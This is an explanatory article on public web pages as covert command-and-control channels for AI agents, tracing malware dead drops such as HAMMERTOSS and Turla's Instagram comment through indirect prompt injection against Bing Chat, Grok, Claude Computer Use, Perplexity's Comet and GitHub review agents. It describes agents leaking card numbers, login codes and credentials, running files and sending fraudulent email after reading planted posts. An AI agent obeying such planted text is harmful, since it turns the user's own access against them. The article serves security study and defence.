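# Public Web Content as a Covert Control Channel for AI Agents

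## What a control channel is and how an AI agent comes to read one

A language model is a program that produces a likely continuation of the text it receives. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, a code runner or a payment account, with little step-by-step supervision. People use agents to look for flats, sort email, write software and buy things. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, in posts, comments, reviews and images. This material sometimes contains instructions, and the agent sometimes carries them out. If the agent later returns to the same page, whoever writes there can keep giving it instructions, and so use an ordinary public page to control someone else's software.

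The idea is older than AI agents. It comes from malware, and so does most of the vocabulary.

### Orders for an infected computer

Command and control, or C2, is the means by which an attacker sends orders to machines or agents already under the attacker's influence. The control channel is the route those orders travel, such as a server, an account or a public page. For example, an attacker may write a malicious program weeks before it infects an office computer through an email attachment, without knowing whether it will reach the receptionist's machine or the payroll server. The attacker wants to decide later whether the program should copy files, send spam or lie idle, and to be able to change that decision. The program therefore checks at intervals a place where the attacker can leave orders.

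The simplest channel is a server that the attacker rents. Nobody else in the office has any reason to contact it, so once a defender notices one machine connecting to the unfamiliar address, they can block it for the whole office with almost no disruption. They can also search the logs for other machines that contacted it and ask the hosting company to shut the server down. If the address is stored in the malicious program, an analyst with a copy of the program can read it there.

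A popular public site takes most of these advantages away. MITRE's *Web Service* (2020), an entry in the American non-profit's catalogue of attacker techniques, gives three reasons. Machines on the network probably contact the big sites already, so a few more requests blend into the "expected noise". The sites encrypt their connections, which keeps a network monitor from reading the traffic. And if the public post only points to a server elsewhere, the attacker can change servers by editing the post. A company could still block GitHub or YouTube, but its own staff would lose access too. Otherwise it depends on the platform to remove the post or the account.

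A post used like this is a dead drop, a term from espionage for a public place where one party leaves a message for another to collect, so that the two never connect directly. Sometimes the message is only an address. Malware from the Turla espionage group, for example, found its control server through an Instagram comment. In other cases the post contains the orders themselves, and MITRE notes that the infected machine may send nothing back. Investigators trying to shut the channel can target the server that an address leads to, but a post that contains the orders may have no server behind it.

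### How a web page gets into an agent

An office computer must be infected with malware before it will follow commands from a web page. An AI agent can follow such commands without being infected, because its owner installed it to read text from strangers and then act.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent by four abilities: it takes in material from its surroundings, keeps track of state over many turns, plans, and changes things through tools. In practice, an agent works in a loop that runs until the task is done. The user gives a task, and the software around the model adds it to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. The context also contains the developer's standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model then outputs a request to use a tool, such as one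 that opens a web page. The software fetches the page and adds its text to the context. From the whole context, the model produces its next output, which may be an answer or a request to open another page, fill in a form, or make a purchase.

The weak point is where the page's text joins the rest of the agent's input. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developer's instructions and third-party text end up in one natural-language context, with no reliable mechanism to preserve the boundary between them. Developers mark which text came from the user and which came from a tool, but the markers are only more text for the model to process.

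In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases, in which visitors typed commands into a web form and the database ran them. Developers fixed this by making the database treat all form input as data. The same fix can't be applied to a language model, because the model only predicts the "next token", a word or piece of a word, and doesn't separate instructions from data. David C calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that someone with fewer powers can trick into using its powers for them. In experiments, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models identify the source of a text more by its style than by its label, so text from a web page can pass for the user's.

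In an indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in material that an agent reads while working, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and gave the first systematic account. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could instead leave text where a search would find it, such as on a website or in a social media post. They tested this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot and small applications of their own. Planted text steered Bing Chat, usually for the rest of the conversation, and requests that the chat window blocked when a user typed them worked when they came from a web page. The effect on Copilot was fragile and much weaker in larger programs.

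Two demonstrations bear directly on control channels. In one, a GPT-4 chat application already compromised by planted text fetched new commands from a stand-in for an attacker's server and changed its behaviour accordingly. In the other, the application stored part of the planted text in its notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the notes, then followed the planted instruction again and talked like a pirate. Both demonstrations used mock-ups with prepared content, so they showed that such attacks were possible but not how often they would happen.

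Models have become much harder to steer since then. The Decoder reported in 2026 that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios of one test. In another test, by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. If the scenarios in the first test were a random sample of attacks, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% would still be consistent with its result at the 95% confidence level. Older and cheaper agents may also visit a public page.

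### Steering once and steering repeatedly

Most published attacks are one-time steering, in which planted content changes what an agent does during a single task. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for help finding an apartment. Text planted in one listing gets the agent to recommend that listing regardless of the user's criteria. Once the task ends, whoever planted the text has no further control over the agent.

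Standing control is different in kind. Here an agent keeps returning to a source for new instructions, so that whoever writes there can redirect it repeatedly, as the research project Agent Commander demonstrated. It needs:

- **An agent that returns.** Its user may have told it to check a page every morning, its normal work may take place on the site (a forum, say, or a project's list of reported bugs), or an earlier planted instruction may send it back.
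- **A source that someone else can edit.** A fixed message can steer an agent again and again, but always in the same direction. Editing is what lets the orders change.
- **Tools that can act.** Anthropic notes that browser agents can open addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files. An agent that can only write summaries can mislead its reader and do little else.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the last two items with two terms from conventional security engineering. An attacker needs a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). Neither term covers the return visit, so the pair fits one-time steering better than standing control.

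*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, first published January 2026) offers a fuller scheme. "Promptware" is the paper's term for prompts that work like malware, and a kill chain is a sequence of attack stages, any of which a defender can try to block. This one has seven stages. Initial access is the arrival of planted text in the model's context. Privilege escalation gets the model past the refusals it learned in training. Reconnaissance finds out which files, tools and accounts are within reach. Persistence keeps the instructions active, command and control lets the attacker change them, and lateral movement spreads them to other agents, users or devices. Actions on objective are the theft, fraud or damage the attacker wanted. Attackers can skip or merge stages, and none of the 36 incidents and studies the paper examines went through more than five.

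Persistence means that planted instructions survive the end of a task, for example in the agent's memory or settings files. Brodt and colleagues distinguish a weaker form, in which text in an old email or calendar entry has no effect until a search happens to retrieve it, from a stronger form, in which text in the agent's long-term memory enters every later conversation. They say command and control requires both persistence and an application that fetches untrusted data from the internet.

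The persistence condition seems too strict if it means that an implanted instruction must make the agent return. An agent whose user has told it to read a certain page every morning will return without one, and whoever edits that page has much the same power over it. One of the paper's own cases of command and control lasted only for a session. Repeated visits seem to be what matters, and persistence is one way to get them.

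Only two of their 36 cases had a command-and-control stage that ran through prompts. In several others, the planted text only got the agent to run ordinary malware, which then contacted an ordinary server without further involving the language model. Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a plain-language essay by the same four authors, explains that the stage still matters because it lets the attacker keep changing the threat's goals, which would otherwise be fixed at the start.

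Researchers have hardly tested attacks that work across sessions. Chu classifies attacks partly by whether they take effect within one call to the model, within one session, or across sessions. In a survey of 116 papers that ran to April 2026, Chu found no benchmark for the cross-session kind. A model's score on single-task tests therefore doesn't measure how it would fare over a month of visits to a page that someone keeps rewriting.

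### What "covert" means

The word covers several situations, and a message can be covert in one of them and perfectly open in the others.

A message can be hidden from human readers in the code and text that a web page contains but a browser never displays. An agent that reads the raw page receives all of it. About 70% of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues collected from the public web were hidden this way. Anyone can find the hidden text by comparing the raw page with the displayed one.

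An attacker may hide a control channel among ordinary traffic, which is the cover that MITRE describes for malware. Anybody can read the post containing the orders, but the attacker conceals that a particular machine is collecting them. Agents probably improve this cover, because reading an obscure forum looks normal for a research agent but a little odd for an office computer that suddenly starts doing it.

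The message may also be visible but go unnoticed. According to OpenAI, the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the plausible requests that fraudsters make of people. A person could read the whole message and take it for routine business. Filters that sort incoming text into malicious and harmless usually miss fully developed attacks of this kind. OpenAI compares the filter's task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

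### A shopping agent reads a review

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a well-reviewed kettle for under £40. The agent searches, picks a promising kettle and opens its product page, which has forty customer reviews. One review, written by the seller of a rival kettle, includes a sentence telling AI assistants to choose the rival instead. A human shopper could see the sentence too, but would ignore it.

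The software around the model now adds the page to the context, which holds the developer's rules, the user's request and forty reviews. Only the label around the whole page separates the odd sentence from the user's request. Reviews are supposed to influence the choice, so the agent cannot ignore them. It should treat the sentence as a suspicious remark from one customer and go on comparing prices and ratings. If it treats the sentence as part of the task instead, its next output is a request to open the rival's page, and the one after that puts the rival kettle in the basket.

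As a last check, OpenAI has its ChatGPT agent ask the user for confirmation before it completes a purchase. The user may well approve the £38 kettle, because it is roughly what they asked for and the request shows the proposed action but not necessarily the sentence that prompted it. The harm is a slightly worse kettle, and the sentence stops influencing the agent once the order is placed.

Now suppose the user had asked the agent to restock the kitchen every month, starting from that same review page. The agent's loop is unchanged, but the reviewer can edit the sentence between visits to name a different product each time. The review has become a control channel, though a weak one as long as the user checks each order properly before approving it.

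## Malware that took orders from Twitter and Instagram, 2009–2018

Criminals used public posts to redirect other people's computers well before anyone could redirect an AI shopping agent that way. The infected computers, called bots, belonged to botnets, which are networks under one operator's control. A bot of that time could only compare a post's text with a pattern written into its code, without understanding what the post meant. Investigators learned much of what they know about these cases by obtaining those patterns.

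### The account "upd4t3"

In August 2009, attackers intermittently knocked Twitter offline by flooding it with traffic. While investigating those attacks, Jose Nazario, who managed security research at the network-security company Arbor Networks, found an unrelated botnet controlled through a Twitter account called "upd4t3". He told Peters (2009), for *Who Are These Followers And Followees of the Twitter Botnet?*, that he had searched Arbor's database of malicious connections for suspicious traffic to Twitter and found a handful of odd-looking accounts, including that one.

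Each of the Twitter account's posts was a single line of apparent gibberish. A common decoding tool turned the line into a link, Goodin (2009) reported in *Twitter transformed into botnet command channel* on the day of the discovery. The links led through the link shortener bit.ly to sites that hosted malware and instructions for the bots, according to Goldman (2009) in *Twitter Used as Botnet Control*.

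The infected PCs read the posts through the account's RSS feed, a text file of recent posts that any program can fetch. Each PC decoded the line, followed the link, then downloaded the file and ran it. Symantec's *Twittering Botnets* (2009) identified the file as a password stealer that had been around since 2003 and imitated the pages of certain Brazilian banks.

The account had seven followers and followed twenty others, including *LIFE* magazine and MC Hammer. These connections didn't help identify the victims, because a bot could fetch the feed without following the account and so never appeared in the follower list. Peters thought the other accounts were probably there for show, since an account that posts regularly to nobody might attract suspicion.

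Bit.ly's automatic count of the clicks on each link gave a better clue, and from it Nazario estimated that the botnet had about 200 infected PCs. Most were in Brazil, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hacker used Twitter to control infected PCs*, which noted that some botnets had hundreds of thousands. Nazario considered the method unsophisticated but effective.

The reports leave unclear how much control the account gave its owner. Symantec's analysts found that the malware read the feed only once, like a settings file. In SC Media's *Twitter used as botnet command-and-control hub*, Nazario said the operator was updating the malware through Twitter every few hours to keep ahead of antivirus software. Both could be right if the operator kept replacing the file and each newly infected PC picked up the current one. In that case, each PC took only one order from Twitter, so the owner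 did not have standing control over it. The owner did have standing control if the same PCs came back every few hours, as Nazario's description suggests.

Twitter's security contact disabled the account within minutes of confirming what it was. Google closed an account of the same name on Jaiku, a similar service it owned, and the operator had already abandoned a third account on Tumblr. Nazario suspected that the operator was using other Twitter accounts. The closures stopped further updates through the known accounts, but they didn't help PCs that already had the password stealer, which sent the data it stole to a separate server.

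The fullest account of how the malware behaved comes from researchers who rebuilt the channel after Twitter had closed it. Kartaltepe, Morales and colleagues (2010), in *Social Network-Based Botnet Command-and-Control*, took a sample of the bot, altered it to read from a server of their own and wrote the posts themselves. With properly encoded posts it went through the whole sequence, from the feed to the link to the download. Then they gave it things it wasn't expecting:

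- **A feed that didn't work.** The bot turned to the Jaiku account, whose name was in its code. When that failed too, it looked up one last web address, which nobody had registered by then, and went quiet.
- **Ordinary sentences and links.** The bot fetched them and did nothing further.
- **The right files under new names.** The bot downloaded them but didn't run them.

In the slides for the paper, Kartaltepe and colleagues list the bot's use of one account name on two sites as a weakness, because it made the botnet easy to dismantle once someone noticed it. This assessment seems fair. The operator saved the cost of a server and avoided the clues that a rented server can give the police, but two companies could shut down the known channel by closing two free accounts.

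### A kit for beginners, and a worm that only looks similar

By May 2010, a free program called TwitterNET Builder let anyone create a botnet controlled through Twitter. The user entered a Twitter username, and the program produced malware that obeyed posts from that account. In *The DIY Twitter Botnet Creator* (2010), the security researcher Christopher Boyd noted that the malware worked only with public accounts and that searching Twitter for its commands showed who was using it. One user posted orders from an account that showed a full name and linked to a homepage, whose registration record gave a home address. Botezatu (2010), of the antivirus company BitDefender, found that the kit's author had built in a second account that could command every bot the kit produced.

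Trend Micro's *Twitter Bot Builder in the Wild* describes the kit as mainly a joke program, and it could not spread by itself. But according to Kaspersky's *Twitter becomes an attractive target for cybercriminals* (2010), a second version let users rename the commands, so investigators could no longer find every account by searching for the original names.

Koobface, the best-known social-network malware of those years, used the networks to spread rather than to receive orders. It appeared in 2008 and spread through messages with subject lines such as "You look just awesome in this new movie". People who clicked were told to update their video player, and the "update" infected their PC. The infected PC then took its orders from a central server, as Facebook explained in *Koobface virus gang unmasked* (2012).

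*The Koobface Botnet and the Rise of Social Malware* tracked the botnet's activity on Facebook and Twitter for one month, using a program that imitated an infected PC. Accounts controlled by the Koobface gang sent malicious links to more than 213,000 users and drew over 157,000 clicks. The defences in place recognised only 27% of the threats and took four days on average to respond. Even a perfect filter would have stopped only new infections, because PCs already in the botnet would have kept receiving commands from its server.

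Koobface's server was hard to remove for good. In November 2010, a British internet provider took three Koobface machines offline after researchers went to the police. Computerwoche's *Researchers take down Koobface servers* warned that the disruption would be temporary, since infected PCs connected through intermediary servers. Facebook disabled the central server the following March and then saw no new Koobface attacks on its site for more than nine months, according to Dark Reading's *Facebook*. By contrast, the platform itself hosted the "upd4t3" channel and could close it in minutes, but only after someone outside had found it.

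### Espionage groups take up the method

Adam Wosotowsky, an engineer at the security company McAfee, expected botnet operators to keep Twitter as a last resort for regaining control of a botnet after losing their usual server. eWeek's *McAfee Examines Botnet Use of Social Networks, Web 2.0* reported his prediction in 2010. Five years later, a much more careful group seemed to be doing something similar.

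FireEye's *HAMMERTOSS* (2015) describes malware that the American security company first identified early that year, on a client's network according to Computerworld's *Russian hackers use Twitter to mask sneaky data theft*. FireEye attributed it to a group it calls APT29 and suspected that the Russian government was behind the group, partly because of its targets and because it kept Moscow working hours and seemed to stop on Russian holidays. American agencies have since identified APT29 as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service, in CISA's *Russian Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR) Cyber Operations*. FireEye thought the group probably kept HAMMERTOSS as a backup in case defenders found its two main tools.

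HAMMERTOSS used a formula to generate a new Twitter username every day and checked for an account with that name, so there was no single account to close. On most days the account didn't exist, and the malware tried again with the next day's name. The operators knew the formula too, so to send an order, they registered the coming day's name and posted a tweet there. The tweet led to an ordinary-looking picture on another site, in one case GitHub. Encrypted orders were hidden in the picture file, a technique called steganography. In the GitHub case, the orders told the malware to list the programs running on the victim's machine and upload the list to a cloud storage account for the operators to collect.

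FireEye worked this out from samples of the malware, and its report shows how hard that would have been without them. Someone who found the picture would see that it contained extra data but would need both the sample and the matching tweet to decrypt it. Knowing which Twitter accounts to watch required the formula that generated their names. Each sample produced a different set of hundreds of names a year, and the group might register only a few of them. The sample FireEye used as its example was set to communicate only on weekdays after 3 April 2015. When the report came out in July, only five of 56 antivirus engines flagged that sample, and only under generic labels.

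FireEye doesn't report a takedown, and expected little from one. Closing an account would have deprived the group of only one day's account name. If a company blocked GitHub, the group could host the pictures elsewhere. If a company started to monitor Twitter, the group could switch to another version of HAMMERTOSS that went straight to a fixed web address. That switch would at least have pushed the group back to a more conventional channel, with an address that defenders could block.

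The other espionage case, Turla's Instagram comment, used a page that belonged to neither the attacker nor the victim. Turla had targeted governments and diplomats for years, and the Slovak security company ESET had long monitored the group. Turla's watering hole attacks compromised websites that the intended victims were likely to visit, especially embassy sites. ESET's *Turla's watering hole campaign* (2017) describes a malicious Firefox extension that the company found while following these attacks. The extension could run files on the victim's computer, copy files to and from it, and list a folder's contents.

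The extension's code contained only part of the address of the server it reported to. The rest was in a comment under a photo on Britney Spears's official Instagram account. The extension tested each comment against a fixed rule and built a bit.ly link from the one that passed. ESET extracted the rule from the code and ran it on the same comments, and only one matched. That comment was posted on 6 February 2017, about a month after the photo, and looked like an ordinary, badly spelled remark from a fan. The link led to a server that Turla had used in earlier attacks.

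Bit.ly's counter, again a rough guide to scale, had recorded only 17 visits to the link in February, around the time of the comment. ESET thought the low number might mean a test run. Packet Storm's *You'll Never Guess Where Russian Spies Are Hiding Their Control Servers* suggests instead that Turla was using the extension for real against a few chosen people. The count fits both explanations, since a group that picks its victims individually would produce few visits either way, and Turla's servers in the wider campaign sent their information-gathering script only to visitors from selected networks. The count may also include repeat visits by one computer or visits by Turla's own staff. ESET had another reason to expect the extension to be short-lived, because it relied on features that Firefox was about to remove.

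It is also uncertain how victims got the extension. The first version of ESET's report got this wrong after a misunderstanding with Google, whose threat analysts had helped with the research. On 21 June, ESET corrected the report to say that a forged copy of a Swiss security company's website could have distributed the extension.

ESET published its report four months after the comment appeared and doesn't mention any removal. Deleting the comment would have left the server running, and Turla could have restored the link with a new comment that passed the same test. The commenter's account was the only obvious one for Instagram to close, because the photo and the page were Spears's. ESET also noted that the attackers could change the server or erase the traces themselves. Firefox 57 was probably a bigger obstacle to them, since it would stop loading extensions of this kind whatever anyone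 did on Instagram.

### Two memes with orders in them

The 2018 case was simpler than HAMMERTOSS, and possibly unfinished. Trend Micro's *Malicious Memes that Communicate with Malware* reports two tweets, posted on 25 and 26 October 2018 from an account created in 2017. Each contained a meme with a short command hidden in the image file. Malware already on the victim's computer checked the account, downloaded the images and extracted the command, which in both cases was to take a screenshot. The malware also supported commands to list running programs, copy the clipboard, and collect usernames and file names.

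The malware read a second public page, on the text-sharing site Pastebin, to get the address of the server where it should send the screenshots. When Trend Micro looked, the page listed a private address, which works only inside a local network. The company thought it might be a temporary placeholder. If so, the malware was receiving orders correctly but couldn't send its results to an attacker outside that network. Trend Micro never saw how the malware reached its victims and doesn't say how many machines it infected.

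Twitter had taken the account offline by 13 December, seven weeks after the first tweet. Trend Micro considered this the only way to stop the threat at its source, since the orders came from nowhere else. The removal was probably complete, which it couldn't have been for HAMMERTOSS. But it left the malware on any infected computer, and there is so little evidence of actual harm that it's hard to say what the removal prevented.

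### How many cases there have been

These cases are famous partly because there are so few of them. In *Abuse of Cloud-Based and Public Legitimate Services* (2023), Al lelah, Theodorakopoulos and colleagues reviewed the academic and industry literature from 2008 to July 2023 and found 91 relevant studies. Twitter appeared as a control channel 13 times, seven of them in demonstrations by researchers and six in reports of real malware. Instagram appeared once. The file-storage site Dropbox appeared most often, 17 times, nine of them in real malware.

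The true numbers must be higher, because a case enters the literature only if somebody finds the malware, works out where its orders come from and publishes the result. HAMMERTOSS shows how much can go wrong at each step. The counts also reflect where security companies have looked. Al lelah and colleagues find that services with more users tend to have more cases, but the relationship is weak. Instagram had 1.6 billion users and one case, while Dropbox had far fewer users and the most cases.

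*Malware Command and Control Over Social Media*, an earlier survey by Radunović and Veinović, discusses how attackers might combine such methods so that they no longer need a server of their own. HAMMERTOSS had come close, using Twitter for the pointer, GitHub to host the orders and cloud storage to hold the stolen files. Defence has received much less attention, and only seven of the 91 studies in the 2023 review proposed a way to detect any of these methods.

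### The pattern in the code

None of these programs could recognize an order by its meaning, so somebody had to specify in advance where the malware should look and exactly what form an order would take. For "upd4t3" that meant a named account, an encoding and particular file names. The kit used a short list of commands, and Turla's extension applied a test to comments. *When Bots Use Social Media for Command and Control* describes another early example, a banking trojan that fetched a profile page on Microsoft's Windows Live and searched it for a fixed string of letters that marked the start of its instructions.

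A fixed pattern keeps the malware from acting on the thousands of harmless posts around the order, and makes it hard for an outsider who doesn't know the pattern to issue orders. But the malware has to carry the pattern onto every computer it infects, so an analyst who gets a copy can extract the pattern, run it over a public page and find the order, as ESET did with the Instagram comments. The match is also good evidence, because the fan comment produced a working link to a known Turla server.

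Finding orders without a copy of the malware is much harder. Kartaltepe and colleagues tried it with a detector that a social network could run on every new post. They trained and tested it on 4,000 ordinary Twitter messages and 400 artificial commands, which were encrypted and then encoded. The detector made no mistakes on standard encodings. For the harder of two altered encodings, the paper's text gives a false alarm rate of 3.25% and a miss rate of 12.5%, but its table reverses the two figures. The researchers estimated that Twitter could spot-check about 15 million messages a day. Even a false alarm rate of 3.25% would flag nearly half a million harmless messages at that volume.

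Results got significantly worse when the researchers mixed the altered commands with other words. They regarded orders in natural language as the extreme case of this problem. A botmaster could use everyday words to stand for commands, and then neither a program nor a human reader might notice anything. For a bot, the programmer has to write in the code words beforehand.

An AI agent needs no such preparation. Its model was trained to act on ordinary language, so an order can be any sentence that the agent takes as part of its task. If one wording fails or a filter starts blocking it, the attacker can try another without changing the agent's software. The agent, including its model, contains no list of the sentences it will obey, so an analyst with a complete copy can't extract one. The analyst can test a suspect page on the agent, but the result applies only to that page, task and model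 version, and it may differ on a second try because a model's output can vary between runs.

HAMMERTOSS wouldn't have run commands from a stranger who replied to one of its operators' tweets. But an agent that follows instructions on a public page may follow them from anyone who can write there, including someone unconnected to the first attacker.

AI agents also make it harder to detect this kind of malware by monitoring the infected machine. Kartaltepe and colleagues built a second detector that monitored programs on a PC, and tested it on 18 ordinary applications, four conventional bots, the "upd4t3" bot and a more advanced bot of their own. It flagged only the last two, one of which was real malware from the wild. The detector flagged a program if it had no window and took no keyboard or mouse input, made requests to social networks, and downloaded program files or archives. There was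 little reason to run such a program on an office PC in 2010, but a coding agent that works overnight, reads a public forum and downloads software packages fits the same description while doing what its owner asked.

Investigators may still be able to find the page that controls an AI agent, as they could with earlier malware. An agent under standing control has to keep returning to a particular page, and the address may be in its user's instructions, its memory or its settings files. An investigator who finds the address can watch the page and ask the platform to act, much as Nazario did with "upd4t3". But analysts could also see from the bot's code which posts counted as orders, while someone investigating an agent has to consider everything on the page that the agent might have read.

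## Public posts and comments that redirected AI agents, 2022–2026

The remote jobs site Remoteli.io ran a Twitter bot that used OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to reply to tweets about remote work. On 15 September 2022, a few Twitter users discovered that the bot would follow instructions they put in a tweet. They got it to repeat embarrassing and ridiculous phrases, according to an Ars Technica article archived as the AI Incident Database's *Report 2070*. Gizmodo reported that the data scientist Riley Goodside had described the weakness in GPT-3 days earlier, and that the AI researcher Simon Willison had named it prompt injection.

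The Decoder reported that some of the bot's replies contained fake news or broke Twitter's rules. Users also got the bot to reveal its original instructions, which were to respond to each tweet with a positive attitude towards remote work, in the "we" form. Crothers, Japkowicz and Viktor (2022) recorded the exchange in *Machine Generated Text* as a real-world example and noted that nobody had yet developed a defence.

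Anyone with a Twitter account could redirect this bot. It could only post text under its own name, so the harm was limited to embarrassing its owner.

The pranksters steered individual replies, but none of them had standing control over the bot. Each tweet seems to have started a separate task that ended when the bot replied, so the next person to tweet about remote work would get the cheerful answer the owner intended. A prankster could redirect the bot again by tweeting again, so this differs from standing control partly in degree. But the bot didn't check a prankster's account for orders, as HAMMERTOSS did with its operators' accounts.

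### Replies as a test for bots

Crothers and colleagues suggested that prompt injection might also help people detect machine-written text. By July 2024, using it this way had become a popular pastime on X (formerly Twitter). IFLScience reported that users who suspected an account was a bot replied with an instruction to drop its task and do something silly.

People had many AI-run accounts they could try to redirect. In August 2024, the Australian security company CyberCX (2024) described a network of at least 5,000 fake X accounts, controlled by a Chinese-language model, that amplified divisive political issues in several Western democracies. The same month, D'Souza (2024), a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, wrote about AI-run accounts that responded to certain replies with a stock message identifying themselves as AI.

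The best-known example, a widely shared screenshot, is weaker evidence. It shows an account that posts Russian propaganda about the war in Ukraine responding to a stranger's request with a cupcake recipe. Day, Jezierska and Woodgate (2026) reproduce the screenshot in *Ignore All Previous Instructions* but label it unverified. They argue that such requests are a peaceful way for ordinary users to resist manipulation, because everyone can see the result and mistaking a person for a bot does little damage. They didn't measure how often such requests work.

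Telling a suspected bot to write a cupcake recipe is a poor test, because a person can post one as a joke. As Day and colleagues point out, a bot that resists the instruction may also pass for a human, which becomes more likely as models improve. Even a successful reply only makes one account look foolish once, and the network's operator keeps control and can go on posting.

### A post that waited for other people's questions

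All of these users wrote directly to the bot they wanted to redirect. In February 2025, the technologist Fabian Stelzer reported that a post on X could also change what an AI told other people. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, ran on X and apparently searched for relevant posts whenever it answered a question. After Stelzer's post, Grok answered any question containing a particular made-up word with a haiku praising an AI product. Willison (2025) called X "one of the most hostile environments I could imagine" for prompt injection.

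This was a demonstration, and few people would type a made-up word by accident. Anyone who could post on X could have tried it, but the result was only text in a chat. It still came closer to ongoing control than the remoteli.io pranks had, because each question containing the word could send Grok back to the same author's posts, and that author could presumably have changed the answer by posting something new.

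### The refrigerator that didn't exist

Also in February 2025, researchers at Columbia University and the University of Maryland reported tests in which the agent reading the post had a credit card. In *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's Computer Use, which lets a Claude model operate a computer, and MultiOn, an agent that worked in the user's web browser.

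The researchers made up an AI-enhanced German refrigerator and built a convincing website for it with a credit card form. They then wrote Reddit posts that directed agents there. They chose an obscure product so that searches would lead a test agent to their posts without drawing in real shoppers, and they did not keep anything entered in the form. Other posts led to sites with instructions for the agent to install a file or send an email.

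MultiOn's owner withdrew the product before the researchers could measure success rates, so all the figures are for Computer Use:

| What the agent did | Where the trial began | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Gave away the user's card number and address | Reddit post | 10 of 10 |
| Gave away the user's card number and address | Direct link to the fake site | 0 of 10 |
| Downloaded an unknown file and ran it | Reddit post | 10 of 10 |
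| Sent a fraudulent email from the user's account | Reddit post | 10 of 10 |

The website offering the file was designed to look suspicious, to test whether the agent would notice. The emails went to the user's parent and asked for money or card details. In earlier, less formal tests, MultiOn had also leaked private data and reliably downloaded and opened an untrustworthy PDF.

These rates are very high, but they measure only what happened after the agent reached the post. The researchers also tested the complete route from the user's request, but they didn't measure how often an ordinary search would lead an agent to such a post, because that would have required flooding popular Reddit pages. Ten successes in ten trials are also compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate as low as 74%. All ten card trials used the same post, so they measure only how reliably that post worked.

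Another experiment suggests that an agent could find planted text by itself. The researchers put a single false document into a test database of more than 10,000 chemistry recipes. When they asked a research agent called PaperQA for the best recipe for a particular chemical, it retrieved the false document in all 100 trials. The document described its recipe as the best method, matching the wording of the question. However, the test database was far smaller than the web and contained no competing advertisements.

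Li and colleagues attribute the difference between the first two rows of the table to agents' trust in established platforms such as Reddit. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of trust. Agents that went straight to the fake site saw neither Reddit nor the post, which described visiting the site as part of the user's request. To separate the effect of the platform from that of the post's wording, the researchers would have needed to put the same post on an unknown website.

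Anyone who could post on Reddit could have written these posts. The agent could browse, fill in forms, run files and use an email account whose login details the researchers had given it. The attacks targeted the researchers' own test accounts, so nobody lost money. The paper does not report a fix by Anthropic, although the company's later models have become much harder to steer in similar tests.

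### A comment that could take over an account

The Columbia agent followed a link from Reddit to a site the attackers controlled. Six months later, Chaikin and Sahib, engineers at the browser company Brave, needed only a Reddit comment to redirect Comet, a browser from the company Perplexity with a built-in AI agent. Their paper, *Agentic Browser Security*, describes the attack. Brave was developing a similar agent and had an obvious interest in exposing flaws in a competitor's, but it published a video of the attack, and Perplexity acknowledged the problem.

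In the demonstration, the user opened a Reddit page and clicked a button to have Comet summarise it. One comment on the page contained instructions that were hidden unless a reader chose to reveal them. Comet followed them. It looked up the user's email address, got a one-time login code from the user's Gmail account, which was already signed in, and posted both in a reply to the comment. Whoever wrote the comment could then take over the user's Perplexity account.

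The user did nothing after the first click. Comet could act on every site where the user was signed in, and Chaikin and Sahib note that this could include a bank or a company's internal systems. The browser rules that stop one website from reading another's data gave no protection here, because the agent was acting with the user's own access to both sites.

Comet's reply carried the stolen data out through the same Reddit thread that had delivered the instructions, so the attacker needed no server. In the malware cases, attackers usually needed a second route for stolen data. HAMMERTOSS, for instance, uploaded it to a cloud storage account. The Reddit comment still steered Comet only once, because Comet read it when the user happened to ask for a summary and nothing prompted it to return.

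Perplexity responded quickly but not completely:

- **25 July 2025:** Brave reported the problem.
- **27 July:** Perplexity acknowledged it and put in a first fix.
- **28 July:** Brave tested the fix and found it incomplete.
- **13 August:** A final test suggested that the hole was closed.
- **20 August:** Brave published its findings. It tested again afterwards, found that Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack, and reported it a second time.

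Chaikin and Sahib describe only a demonstration and report no real victims. The second report gives reason for caution about claims that such a vulnerability has been "patched", since an attacker can always reword a comment.

Brave later found similar weaknesses in other products. In a follow-up quoted in Willison's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, it called the problem "a systemic challenge facing the entire category of AI-powered browsers". Sahib has since written in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations when it released its ChatGPT Atlas browser.

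### Review agents on GitHub

Comet's users had to click a button to start the agent, but a stranger can often start one on GitHub, the largest site for hosting software projects. Anyone with an account can usually report a bug in a public project (an "issue") or propose a change to its code (a "pull request"). Other users can comment on both. Many projects now have an AI agent that reads these contributions as they arrive, and the agent often runs on a machine that also holds passwords and access keys.

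In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, showed that public text could redirect AI agents from three companies. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes the attacks. Anthropic's code security review agent ran the attacker's commands and published access credentials as though they were one of its findings. Google's agent disclosed a full access key. GitHub's Copilot agent searched for secrets after reading a comment hidden from human visitors.

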